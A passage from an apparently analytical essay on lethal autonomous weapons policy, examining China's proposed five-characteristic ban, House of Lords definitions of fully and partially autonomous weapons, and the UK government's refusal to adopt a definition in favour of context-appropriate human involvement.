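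The last two paragraphs also weaken the standard. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, and how to carry them out, according to its national situation. China recommends restraint in research, training for developers and users, human-machine interaction throughout the life cycle, and exchanges of experience between states. It suggests that ethical norms might come first. It does not propose outside checks on whether a country's weapons can actually be suspended.

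### Sixteen combinations

China's two classes leave out many weapons. A lethal weapon may have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which gives 16 combinations. The only combination China plainly wants to ban is the one with all four. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, allow people to suspend it, and comply with distinction, so it must lack three of the characteristics. Paragraph 13 does not mention the fourth, learning, so at most two combinations are acceptable. The one with learning is doubtful, since it is hard to call a weapon reliable if its abilities grow beyond what people expect. The other 13 combinations fall in neither class.

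Each row of the table covers four combinations, because a weapon may or may not kill indiscriminately and may or may not learn beyond expectations.

| Does a person intervene during the task? | Can anyone stop the weapon? | Combinations | Plainly banned | Possibly acceptable | In neither class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
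| No | No | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 16 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

"Possibly" is necessary because a weapon can fit neither of China's two descriptions. A weapon lacks the characteristic of autonomy if a person intervenes at some point in the task, but it is acceptable only if people always control it. An abort command that works only for the first half of a flight makes termination possible, but it does not let anyone suspend the weapon at any time. Many weapons in the first row would therefore fail China's description of acceptable weapons too.

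Some of the 16 combinations make little sense. If the power to stop a weapon is a form of control, no weapon can be both free of human control and stoppable, which rules out the four combinations in the third row. Of the 12 that remain, nine are in neither class. It is also hard to imagine a weapon that kills regardless of its target while a person chooses the targets. Excluding the four remaining combinations of that kind leaves eight, and five of those are still in neither class.

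This gap matters because it contains real weapons. If an army launches the radar-hunting munition without a data link, nobody intervenes and nobody can stop it. But the munition looks only for radars that match its stored description, and its software does not change. It has two of the four characteristics, so China would not ban it, even though it is not under human control in the sense of paragraph 13.

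Treating every weapon outside the ban as acceptable would close the gap between banned and acceptable weapons, but a weapon that nobody can stop would then count as acceptable, contrary to paragraph 13. Banning every weapon that is not acceptable would also close the gap, but it would extend the ban far beyond weapons with all five characteristics. China has not chosen either option. It said that the classification should not hamper further discussion of the definition, which suggests that it did not regard the scheme as finished. Existing law still applies to weapons that fall in neither category.

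### "Not limited to" and "all of the five"

The paper is also ambiguous about whether the list is complete. In paragraph 11, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five, but in paragraph 12 it suggests a legal instrument to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

An open list can make a ban wider or narrower. If states may add other grounds for calling a weapon unacceptable, the ban could grow, for example to include all weapons that target people. If they may add characteristics that a weapon must have in addition to the five, the ban could only shrink.

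In paragraph 12, China describes weapons with all five characteristics as clearly posing significant humanitarian risks, but does not say that a weapon with only three of them is harmless. That paragraph alone does not settle whether a weapon must have all five to be banned. One could read the proposal as a first step that begins with the case nobody would defend. But Acheson reports that when Canada asked about lethality, China insisted that the five had to be taken together. That answer makes it difficult to read the list as a set of separate grounds for a ban. The words "not limited to" still leave room for a second, wider category, but China does not propose one in the paper.

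In a paper for the same session, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This ban is also limited, because a weapon that an officer launches is arguably within a chain of command. But unlike China's ban, it could still apply to a weapon that distinguishes between targets or never learns anything new.

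### Would the ban cover anything?

Critics mostly object that the ban would cover almost nothing. Kania wrote in 2018 that it could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the autonomous weapons it left out. It would not cover a weapon that could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or one with a fail-safe for malfunctions. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University likewise calls the threshold "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out many capabilities that China itself is developing. Weapons with those capabilities might still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, or to take feasible precautions, in surroundings more confusing than their designers expected.

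China would probably give up little under its own ban. Kania doubted that the Chinese military would want to use fully autonomous weapons, because the technology was still brittle and the military's command culture favours central control. A military that hesitates to give its officers much freedom has little reason to want a weapon it cannot stop and whose abilities it cannot foresee.

Banning the use of these weapons might not change the law, because one of the five characteristics is indiscriminate killing, and IHL already forbids the use of weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other four characteristics only make the ban narrower than the existing prohibition. Canada made a related point in July 2022 about the European paper, which said that states "should" not develop or use weapons incapable of complying with IHL. Canada wanted "must", because this was already an obligation.

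This objection is very strong against the 2018 proposal, which concerned only use. It is somewhat weaker against the 2022 paper, in which China refers to prohibiting the weapons and does not repeat the limit to use. China does not say in the paper whether the prohibition would cover development and production, but a treaty that covered them would add something to existing law. Even a ban on use alone might give states a clearer rule to cite.

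In interviews with researchers, Chinese delegates have rejected the criticism that China's definition is too narrow. They said that technology was advancing quickly and that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Other states share part of this worry. Nigeria, for example, told the July 2022 session that autonomous weapons might become able to evolve by themselves, which would make them harder to control. The fact that such weapons do not exist yet is not a valid objection to a ban, since blinding lasers were banned preemptively.

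However, the delegates' reply concerns only weapons without human oversight. Such weapons may well be close, and some munitions already operate without oversight after launch, but China would not ban a weapon for that alone. The weapon would also have to kill regardless of its target and learn beyond human expectations, and the delegates give no reason to expect these characteristics to appear together. If American weapons without oversight are the danger, the ban would offer China little protection, because it would exempt any that could recognise a tank.

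Mako also notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a weapon has substantial autonomy but is not fully autonomous. This applies to weapons in the gap between China's two classes, but less to acceptable weapons, because the person who can always suspend such a weapon is at least an obvious one to question when it kills civilians. Mako describes the Chinese standard as "meaningful" human control and "appropriate" human involvement, but the 2022 paper contains neither phrase, and "always under human control" is stricter than both. Compliance with this standard is hard to check. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review its weapons under Article 36, but according to Mako it discloses very little about these reviews, much like other major powers.

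Kania suggested that China might want to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion, while keeping its own freedom to develop the weapons. The Chinese military treats international law partly as a way to restrict its adversaries, a practice it calls legal warfare. But Kania also cites research showing that China has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that restricted its own forces. Her suggestion is plausible but hard to test, and the definition is equally narrow whatever China's motives.

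### Waiting until the conditions are mature

In 2016 China supported a protocol, and in April 2018 it said it wished to negotiate and conclude one. It has since attached a condition. In a 2024 statement quoted by Mako, China supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 its delegation told a UN General Assembly committee that it supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first seek consensus on working characterisations of the weapons and on the scope of regulation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025).

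Agreeing on a definition first could keep delegates from negotiating about different things. But definitions and scope are usually among the hardest parts of a negotiation, so a state that insists on settling them first is asking for much of the result before the talks begin. The condition also gives China a good deal of control over when talks begin, because China regards the CCW as the right forum and can block agreement on a definition there under the consensus rule.

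A month after that statement, China submitted its *Working paper* (2025) to the annual meeting of the treaty's parties. The paper is mostly about landmine clearance, the convention's membership and international cooperation. One paragraph, on military AI, supports further work by the expert group, "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible", and refers to China's earlier position papers on military AI and its ethics. The paper does not mention the five characteristics, human control over weapons or a new treaty, but these omissions probably mean little in a paper about the convention as a whole. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, found that China's contributions to the expert group through 2025 still required all five characteristics together, and saw no sign that this would soon change.

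Chinese officials have also made broader statements about control. In 2024 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that relevant weapon systems should remain under human control. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that people must control all relevant weapon systems and warned against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions. Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In June Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

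If "relevant" covers every lethal autonomous weapon, Shen's standard excludes 12 of the 16 combinations in the table, all but those in the first row, whereas China's proposed treaty would ban only one. A government can disapprove of a weapon without wanting a treaty against it. But a delegate who hears that China wants weapons under human control at all times could easily assume that it would ban all 12, which China does not propose in its 2022 paper.

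In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report that included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which brought one of China's conditions closer to being met. The following week Austria argued that the agreed elements should serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol. China welcomed the report and said it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention, according to a United Nations transcript. It asked the coming review conference to agree on "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, but did not say whether that mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

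## The House of Lords definitions and why the government refused them

China wants states to agree on what an autonomous weapon is before they negotiate about it. The British government avoids defining autonomous weapons, although House of Lords committees have repeatedly asked it for a definition that other states would recognise.

Those committees can only advise. They question witnesses and publish recommendations, and the government has two months to reply, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The Ministry of Defence decides British weapons policy and can reject a recommendation. The whole House may debate a report on a motion to "take note", but this does not approve the recommendations. The definitions a Lords committee proposed in 2023 are therefore not binding and do not describe British policy.

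### A weapon that understands what its commander wants

The Ministry of Defence used to have an unusually demanding definition of an autonomous system. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), its manual for commanders and planners, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still oversee it. People can predict its overall activity but perhaps not each individual action.

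By this standard the radar-hunting munition is automated, because it follows a rule when it compares a signal with a stored description. To be autonomous, it would have to accept an order such as "keep the enemy's air defences quiet until the bombers are home" and work out whether to attack a radar, wait near it or leave it alone. According to the manual, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all". Britain had none and did not intend to develop any. The manual also warned that manufacturers often describe as autonomous a product that the British military would consider automated.

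Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, pointed out in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that a government gives up nothing by promising not to develop weapons that nobody can build. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told Army Technology that the ministry had adopted a sense of "autonomous" related to free will. Roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. In a later submission to the Lords, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts agreed that the words about higher-level intent had deserved criticism.

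The ministry had reason to draw its distinction, because a commander who can predict a weapon's behaviour can judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. But knowing the rules a weapon follows is not enough to predict what it will attack. A commander may know exactly how the munition matches signals and still not know that an airport radar in the search area emits a signal like the target's.

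In April 2018 the Lords committee on artificial intelligence found the ministry's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other states, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. It asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree on new wording within eight months. It also warned that unclear terms could lead Britain into an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Officials could allow this drift without meaning to. If they classify each new weapon as automated because it does not understand intent, they can approve a series of weapons that each need less human involvement than the last, without ever having to decide whether to continue.

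Weapons were a small part of that inquiry. The committee considered 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions of oral testimony over nine months, according to *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record. Its report covered AI in general, from health data to jobs, and included only 13 paragraphs on weapons. The committee admitted that it had lacked the time to deal with weapons properly and said they merited a full inquiry.

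The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It said it would keep its definition while it waited for the expert group in Geneva. When the Lords debated the report that November, the committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, complained that the ministry was relying on a distinction "which no other country shares". In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, suggests to ministers that the expert discussion "will never end".

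Ministers gave their best defence in a later written answer, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces. The committee wanted a definition like the one "used by the rest of the world", and ministers replied that the rest of the world had not agreed on one. This was true, and the committee's wording invited the reply, but it did not justify keeping the old definition. The American and ICRC definitions both depend on what a weapon does without a person, and adopting either would have brought Britain much closer to the other delegations.

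Article 36, one of the critics, advised Britain in July 2018 not to rush into redefining autonomous weapons. A new ministry paper on human-machine teaming had repeated the old definition but also discussed autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task, which the group welcomed. Article 36 thought officials would do more good by explaining what control a person must keep when choosing targets and applying force.

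### From an unusual definition to none

The Lords warned in a follow-up report that the failure to align the definition with those of international partners would hamper a planned defence centre for autonomy. In February 2021, ministers agreed in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that official definitions should not diverge from those of allies. They had accepted NATO's general definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". But these apply to any autonomous system, including one that carries supplies, and the British entry for autonomous weapons in the government's own comparison was "No operative definition".

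The other entries in that comparison partly support the government's claim that there was no common standard to adopt. The American definition, from the Pentagon, includes supervised weapons. The French one requires a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. The Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of states that speak collectively in the Geneva talks, counts weapons that select and engage targets without direct human control or supervision. A ship's missile defence with a sailor watching it is autonomous under the American definition but not under the other two, so the government could not have aligned with both the United States and France.

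The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the 2017 manual, according to its web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*. In 2018 the Lords had objected to a definition that no existing weapon could meet, and by 2023 they were objecting to the lack of any definition.

### "Fully" and "partially" autonomous

In January 2023, the Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems under Lord Lisvane, beginning the full inquiry that the 2018 committee had wanted. Its 13 members included Browne, Clement-Jones and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces. They heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones. They also visited the military's operational headquarters at Northwood. In PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, Lisvane named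 definition as the first difficulty.

One witness, Christian Enemark, told the committee that the government seemed uncomfortable with the term "autonomous weapons systems" and would rather have a policy on "AI-enabled weapons systems", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The two terms cover different things. A gun that follows simple rules to fire on approaching missiles can attack without an operator but may not need AI, while a program that uses AI to suggest targets to an officer does not attack anything itself. A policy written only for AI-enabled weapons might therefore miss some weapons that other states discuss in Geneva.

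The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In Recommendation 5, it asked the government to adopt two operational definitions "without further delay". A *fully* autonomous weapon system is one that "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" after someone has activated it, with no "further intervention" from an operator. *Partially* autonomous systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions, and the committee's examples are identifying a target, classifying it, intercepting it and engaging it.

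The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's. The word "further" implies that a person has already intervened once, by activating the weapon, so the definition avoids the difficulty with China's requirement that people be absent from the entire process. The word "can" means that the weapon only has to be able to finish the attack without an operator, so it still counts if an operator is watching and ready to abort. The Pentagon says this explicitly about supervised weapons. The committee did not, but its wording leads to the same result, because an operator who watches and does nothing has not intervened.

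The Lords discussed missile defence at sea, an obvious test of the definitions, when they debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member of the committee and former defence minister, described Phalanx, a gun on most of the Royal Navy's major ships. The crew can use it manually or let it identify incoming targets and open fire by itself. Hamilton said he would be surprised if ships in the Red Sea were not using the automatic mode against Houthi missiles. In that mode, the gun identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A witness from the ICRC had already told the committee that the ICRC's similar definition covers air defences on warships and protection systems on tanks, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

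Phalanx may still fall outside the committee's definition because of the words "with lethal force". If they describe what the gun can do, it qualifies, because its shells could kill someone. If they describe the effect on the target, it doesn't, because a missile has nobody in it. On that second reading, the radar-hunting munition would also fall outside the definition whenever it attacked an unattended radar. The committee presumably did not intend a munition's classification to depend on whether anyone was at the radar, and it could have avoided the problem by deleting "with lethal force".

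Its definition of a partially autonomous weapon is much looser. It sets no minimum or maximum level of autonomy. A missile that homes on an aircraft the pilot has chosen arguably qualifies, because it handles the interception itself. Fully autonomous weapons also have decision-making autonomy in critical functions, so only the word "partially" excludes them. The examples of critical functions leave out selection, although it is one of the three functions in the definition of a fully autonomous weapon. A weapon that found and disabled people entirely by itself, but did not kill them, would be partially autonomous at most, because only that definition includes "lethal force".

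The committee could have called a weapon partially autonomous if it performs one or two of the three functions by itself. That would have separated the two classes cleanly, but it would still have grouped the pilot's homing missile with a drone that finds its own targets and asks permission to fire. The committee included a second class on the grounds that autonomy "exists on a spectrum" and may be present in some functions and absent in others. The ministry's 2022 AI strategy similarly has a scale of five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous".

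Neither definition forbids anything. The committee called for a swift international agreement, but it wanted to prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with IHL, whether fully or partially autonomous. A fully autonomous missile defence system in open sea may be lawful, while a partially autonomous drone may be unlawful if it keeps proposing ambulances as targets and its operator keeps approving them. The committee also recommended training for people who use autonomous weapons, which suggests it did not mean to abolish them. Hamilton had worried that the other members might be "somewhat Luddite" and was relieved that they were not.

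### Would a definition go out of date?

The government argued against a definition even before the committee reported. In written evidence, the ministry said that terms such as autonomous weapon had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that a narrow definition might soon be outdated and hinder the international talks.

Definitions that name a technology can become outdated, as the government argued. The ICRC's witness agreed, and concluded that a definition should describe how a weapon applies force. The committee's wording does this, so it would apply equally to a weapon that matches radar signals against a list and to one that runs on a neural network. The American definition does not name a technology either, and the Pentagon left it almost unchanged in its 2023 revision.

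Earl Attlee, a Conservative who did not sit on the committee, defended the ministry in the debate, arguing that a definition might exclude developments nobody had anticipated. Browne replied, in effect, that a provisional definition would at least show what ministers currently thought, and that they could amend it as the technology changed. He compared regulating undefined weapons to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour".

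The point about words acquiring extra meanings is harder to assess. "Autonomous weapon" suggests killer robots to many people, and a minister who applied the term to a gun on a frigate could expect alarming headlines. But an official definition would be one way to tell people that the term also covers such guns.

### A definition as the starting point for a ban

In February 2024, the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) formally declined to adopt an "official or operative definition" of autonomous weapons "at this time". Ministers said that they respected the committee's argument and acknowledged that definitions help people to make and discuss policy. Their main worry was a "strong tendency" in the international debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty prohibiting certain systems. They did not accuse the committee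 of wanting this, but called it a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) ridiculed the suggestion that adopting a definition would expose Britain to Russian military action. This slightly misstated the government's claim, which was that a definition would lead to a treaty and the treaty would weaken British forces.

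Each step of that claim needs support. The United States has had an official definition since 2012, and this has not led it to negotiate a ban. France has a definition too. The states that want a treaty already have several definitions to start from, including the ICRC's, so they lose very little if Britain refuses to provide one. Like Israel, Britain could block an unwelcome text in the CCW or decline to join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Some campaigners also want less than the government fears. According to Hamilton, witnesses from Stop Killer Robots told the committee, when asked, that their campaign did not apply to Phalanx.

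The government's forecast has some basis, however. Watts observes that states and other groups try to define these weapons in ways that suit their own interests, as the Geneva talks show. If an official British definition covered Phalanx, a hostile delegation could cite it to criticise the Royal Navy's use of the gun. Ministers would have to reply that the gun is fully autonomous but acceptable, which is a reasonable answer but more awkward than not having to give one. In its 2024 response, the government almost gives this answer, saying that a high-speed defensive air system might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a city.

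It would be especially awkward because ministers keep giving the same assurance. The Earl of Minto, replying for the government in the April debate, told the House that Britain does "not possess fully autonomous weapons systems" and has no intention of developing them, which is nearly word for word what the 2017 manual said. In 2017 a reader could look up the ministry's definition of "autonomous" and see that the assurance was true but undemanding. The ministry has since withdrawn that definition but still gives the assurance, so nobody outside can now check it. Under the committee's definition it might well be false, depending on how one reads "lethal force". Clement-Jones made a similar point in the debate, saying that the lack of a definition allows ministers to give the assurance. The government has never given this as a reason for refusing to adopt one, but it is probably the most immediate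 practical effect.

### What a weapon could do and what people let it do

The government also objected to the content of the committee's definitions. It argued that they focus on how a system might perform during one part of its life cycle and ignore controls that apply at other points. Under these definitions, a ban could cover a weapon because of what it might do, even if people prevent it from "displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice".

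This is a fair criticism of the word "can". Suppose the army buys radar-hunting munitions whose software could carry out a whole attack, but locks them so that each needs an operator's approval before diving. Read literally, the committee's definition makes these fully autonomous weapons, although none of them will ever attack by itself. A treaty that used the definition to ban fully autonomous weapons would ban them but allow a munition that looked the same and had simpler software. The committee could have met the objection if it had defined each weapon according to how its users have configured it.

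One reason to keep the word is that the lock may be a software setting, which the army could remove in an afternoon if the enemy began to jam its radio links. Attlee expected something similar in Ukraine. If a country fighting for survival has drones that could select and attack targets by themselves, Attlee said, it will have to use that capability once jamming cuts the drones off from their operators, unless a treaty forbids it. If Attlee is right, a weapon's capabilities are a better guide to how an army will use it in a desperate war than the army's peacetime controls. People who review the weapon or write its operating rules need to know about both.

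The government also rejected "any suggestion" that a definition could by itself decide which weapons are unlawful, but the committee had not suggested this. In the same report, the committee asked for human control at every stage of the life cycle and for proof that weapons would comply with IHL on the battlefield. A definition only identifies the weapons to which such requirements apply. A firearms law, for example, treats an unloaded rifle in a locked cabinet as a firearm, which is why the owner must keep the cabinet locked.

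The ministry's own policy already relies on a similar description. According to the committee's summary, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for AI weapon systems that identify, select and attack targets. Those are the three functions in the committee's definition, with "attack" in place of "engage". The government therefore has a working idea of which weapons need special care that resembles the definition it refused. It declines only to call these weapons autonomous, or to say whether a weapon that can do the same things without AI belongs in the same category.

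Minto added that IHL already governs the weapons, so defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use". Israel reasons similarly. But the committee had mainly wanted a definition for making policy and taking part in the international talks. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, understood the government's fear of legal pitfalls but thought the lack of an agreed term must make conversations harder with partners, including the companies that build the weapons. An engineer designing a control for "fully autonomous" operation needs to know what the term means, even if IHL already governs the weapon.

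### What adversaries might do with a definition

The government's last reason was that hostile states would exploit a definition. It expects them to use "international pressure and legal instruments" to constrain legitimate British research while they pursue unsafe weapons themselves. Minto repeated this in the debate and said a swift international agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries".

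Some peers agreed. The Earl of Erroll worried that many countries would claim to support humanitarian law without following it, and would use it to restrict those that obey it. His example was the treaty on cluster munitions, which Britain joined while several serious military powers, including an ally, stayed out. The treaty does show unequal restraint, but it is an odd example for his argument because he supported it and called cluster munitions "most appalling". A country may reasonably accept a rule that its enemies reject if it thinks the weapon is bad enough.

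The example also concerns a treaty, whereas a national definition binds only the government that adopts it, which can later withdraw it, as the ministry did with the 2017 definition. The government's argument about adversaries therefore depends on its forecast that a definition would lead to a treaty. It is also not clear which adversary would press for one. Russia, the only potential adversary the government named when it refused a definition, has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since at least 2018. China says that it wants one, but a treaty based on its five characteristics would restrict almost no British weapons.

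Vagueness can also help adversaries. Browne reminded the House of evidence from Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, who feared that the present latitude in definitions lets unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Britain says it will identify irresponsible military uses of AI and hold those responsible to account. But it has no official definition of a fully autonomous weapon, so a state it accused of using one could ask what the term means.

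The committee's claim that Britain could not "engage fully" in international discussions without a definition is weak, because Britain has been active in Geneva without one and was among the sponsors of the good practices proposed there in 2022. Lisvane told the House that a definition would make the country more influential, and several witnesses also thought it would help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that the lack of specificity was damaging cooperation between governments. A definition would probably have made British statements clearer, but it is much less certain that it would have changed anyone's mind, since the United States has had one throughout and has not persuaded the supporters of a treaty.

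The government's reasons are stronger arguments against a treaty than against a definition. It could have adopted the committee's wording with a few corrections, stated that many fully autonomous weapons are lawful, and continued to oppose a ban, which is roughly what the Pentagon does. This would have carried a small political risk, but Parliament would have been able to tell what ministers mean when they say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

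### The debate of April 2024 and afterwards

Computer Weekly described the Lords as split over their committee's report, with some peers arguing for more caution and others for less restraint. Houghton, who had signed the report, asked the minister not to let "undue caution" inhibit progress. Lord Stevens thought it would be a category mistake to regulate AI as a separate class of weapon, since it is a range of general-purpose technologies. The committee's definitions do not mention AI, so his objection does not apply to them. Lord Mitchell, another committee member, called the government's reply tepid and sometimes wrong.

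Attlee supported the ministry but also gave the debate its best example of why the category matters. In his example, a drone finds a battalion's armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while their crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that morning's intelligence would realise that the unit had given up and must not be attacked, but a drone might register only a perfect target. Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. Jamming gives an army a reason to let the drone decide, while the campfire example shows what can go wrong if it does. Both examples concern a drone that identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator, which is what the committee meant by fully autonomous.

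Lisvane asked whether the government might yet change its mind, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked whether it would reopen the question. Minto refused, but neither his speech nor the written response ruled out adopting a definition later. Anderson, whose party came to power that July, had suggested an agreed framework as an alternative. The Ministry of Defence later issued detailed instructions on military AI. *JSP 936 Part 1* tells the ministry's staff how to put its ethical principles into practice.

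It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted an official definition since the debate. On 5 June 2026 Baroness Helic, a Conservative, was still asking ministers in the Lords whether they were committed to meaningful human control over lethal force, and whether they supported efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Langford's (2026) report of the exchange, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*, mentions no official definition. That is weak evidence either way, because the June 2026 debate was about AI's effect on society as a whole.

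The government has lost one of its oldest reasons for waiting. In 2018 ministers said they would await the outcome of the expert group in Geneva, and the group's report of September 2026 contains a characterisation of the weapons, which Britain did not block. But accepting a characterisation for a negotiation does not automatically make it national policy, so the ministry could accept the wording in Geneva and still decline to say whether Phalanx fits it.

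## The British government's substitute: human involvement suited to the context

British ministers have declined to define autonomous weapons and instead describe how people should be involved in using them. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK Government committed to "meaningful human control" of military AI, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement" across a system's life cycle. Ministers say they oppose creating or using autonomous weapons that would operate without such involvement.

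This is roughly what campaigners at Article 36 recommended in 2018, when they thought officials would do more good by explaining human control than by redefining autonomy. Ministers have since explained much about human control, but they have not specified the minimum level of human involvement.

### What counts as involvement

The government counts as human involvement every point in a system's life cycle at which "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people" use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what the system does. Many of these people are far from the battlefield. For the radar-hunting munition, they include the engineer who writes the stored description of the enemy radar, the lawyer who reviews the weapon and the officer who chooses the search area.

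The human involvement that the British government requires need not include watching the munition in flight. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a Ministry of Defence policy statement on military AI, says this involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through the weapon's operating parameters. An army that sets a search area and a time limit, launches the munition and then loses contact with it may therefore meet the requirement.

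The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react, so a rule that someone must always supervise them in real time could get the crew killed. British forces have already operated air defences within set parameters for decades, as Watts told the Lords.

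How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the weapon's purpose, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks in its behaviour and the regulations that apply. The government says that an engagement at sea or high-speed air defence "might warrant" more autonomy than a complex urban environment. At sea, an object approaching a warship at high speed is very probably a missile, the crew has seconds to respond, and there are usually few civilians nearby. In a city, a van may be military or civilian, and the street may fill with people while the weapon is overhead.

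The contrast is persuasive partly because, in each case, speed and surroundings favour the same level of human involvement. They conflict when a gun defends an airbase on the edge of a city. The missiles arrive as fast as they do at sea, but stray shells and debris fall on houses. The government's list of factors would help an officer think about this case but not decide which factor should prevail.

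### Before, during and after an attack

The government groups its controls into three periods. Before forces use a weapon, the controls are policy, risk management, testing, training and the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament in September 2022 that serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out these reviews.

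The Lords committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review of a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. The government set no threshold. It replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon, and admitted that learning systems might require changes to the review process. If engineers retrain a munition's software every month on new battlefield images, each update may be too small to count as material, but after a year the munition may recognise targets quite differently from the version the lawyers approved.

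The government accepted almost all of the committee's recommendation on training. It said operators should know enough about a weapon and its limitations to override its decisions, but need not know as much as a software engineer. The ministry was also exploring a separate trade of AI operators, with licences and regular recertification.

During use, people control the weapon by following a targeting process, setting the weapon's parameters, monitoring its performance and managing the battlespace, which includes keeping friendly forces out of its way. For the radar-hunting munition, staff would first confirm that enemy radars were in the area and estimate the danger to civilians. An officer would then set where and when the munition could operate and which types of radar it could attack. If it had a data link, someone could also check that it was behaving as expected.

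People can be more involved than this. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network that will combine data from many sensors to help people choose targets. In one hypothetical case, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The preliminary identification of the rest passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

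Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology at Queen Mary University of London, predicts in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* that human involvement will come to mean "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny". Schwarz was thinking of Israel's use of AI to propose targets in Gaza. If the prediction is right, counting the points at which a person is involved reveals little about how much control anyone has, because control depends on how carefully people check what they approve.

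Reports, investigations and updates follow the weapon's use. If the munition destroys an airport radar, investigators may discover that the stored description was too broad. Engineers can then narrow it, and the lawyers may have to review the weapon again. These controls come too late to help the people at the airport, but they can prevent a second mistake. They work best when the weapon keeps a record or somebody can reach the site. A munition that had no data link and destroyed itself on impact may leave investigators with very little evidence.

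The government calls this a layered approach. People at one stage can catch what others missed, but officials can also cite extensive involvement at one stage when there is none at another. The Lords committee had asked for human control "consistently embedded at all stages", especially when a weapon selects and attacks targets. In one passage of its reply, the government says only that control must always be "considered" across the life cycle.

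### From the Geneva papers to the ministry's rulebook

The UK Government says two papers it submitted to the Geneva expert group in 2018 and 2020 already described this life-cycle approach. Israel also bases its argument on the whole life cycle, but it regards human control as at most a means of obeying the law, whereas Britain treats it as a commitment derived from its legal obligations.

In 2022 Britain proposed that the expert group write an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, together with agreed best practice. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists this proposal separately from the principles and good practices that Britain put forward with five other states that year. The document might have made "context-appropriate" more precise, since delegates would have had to agree on what the law requires in particular settings.

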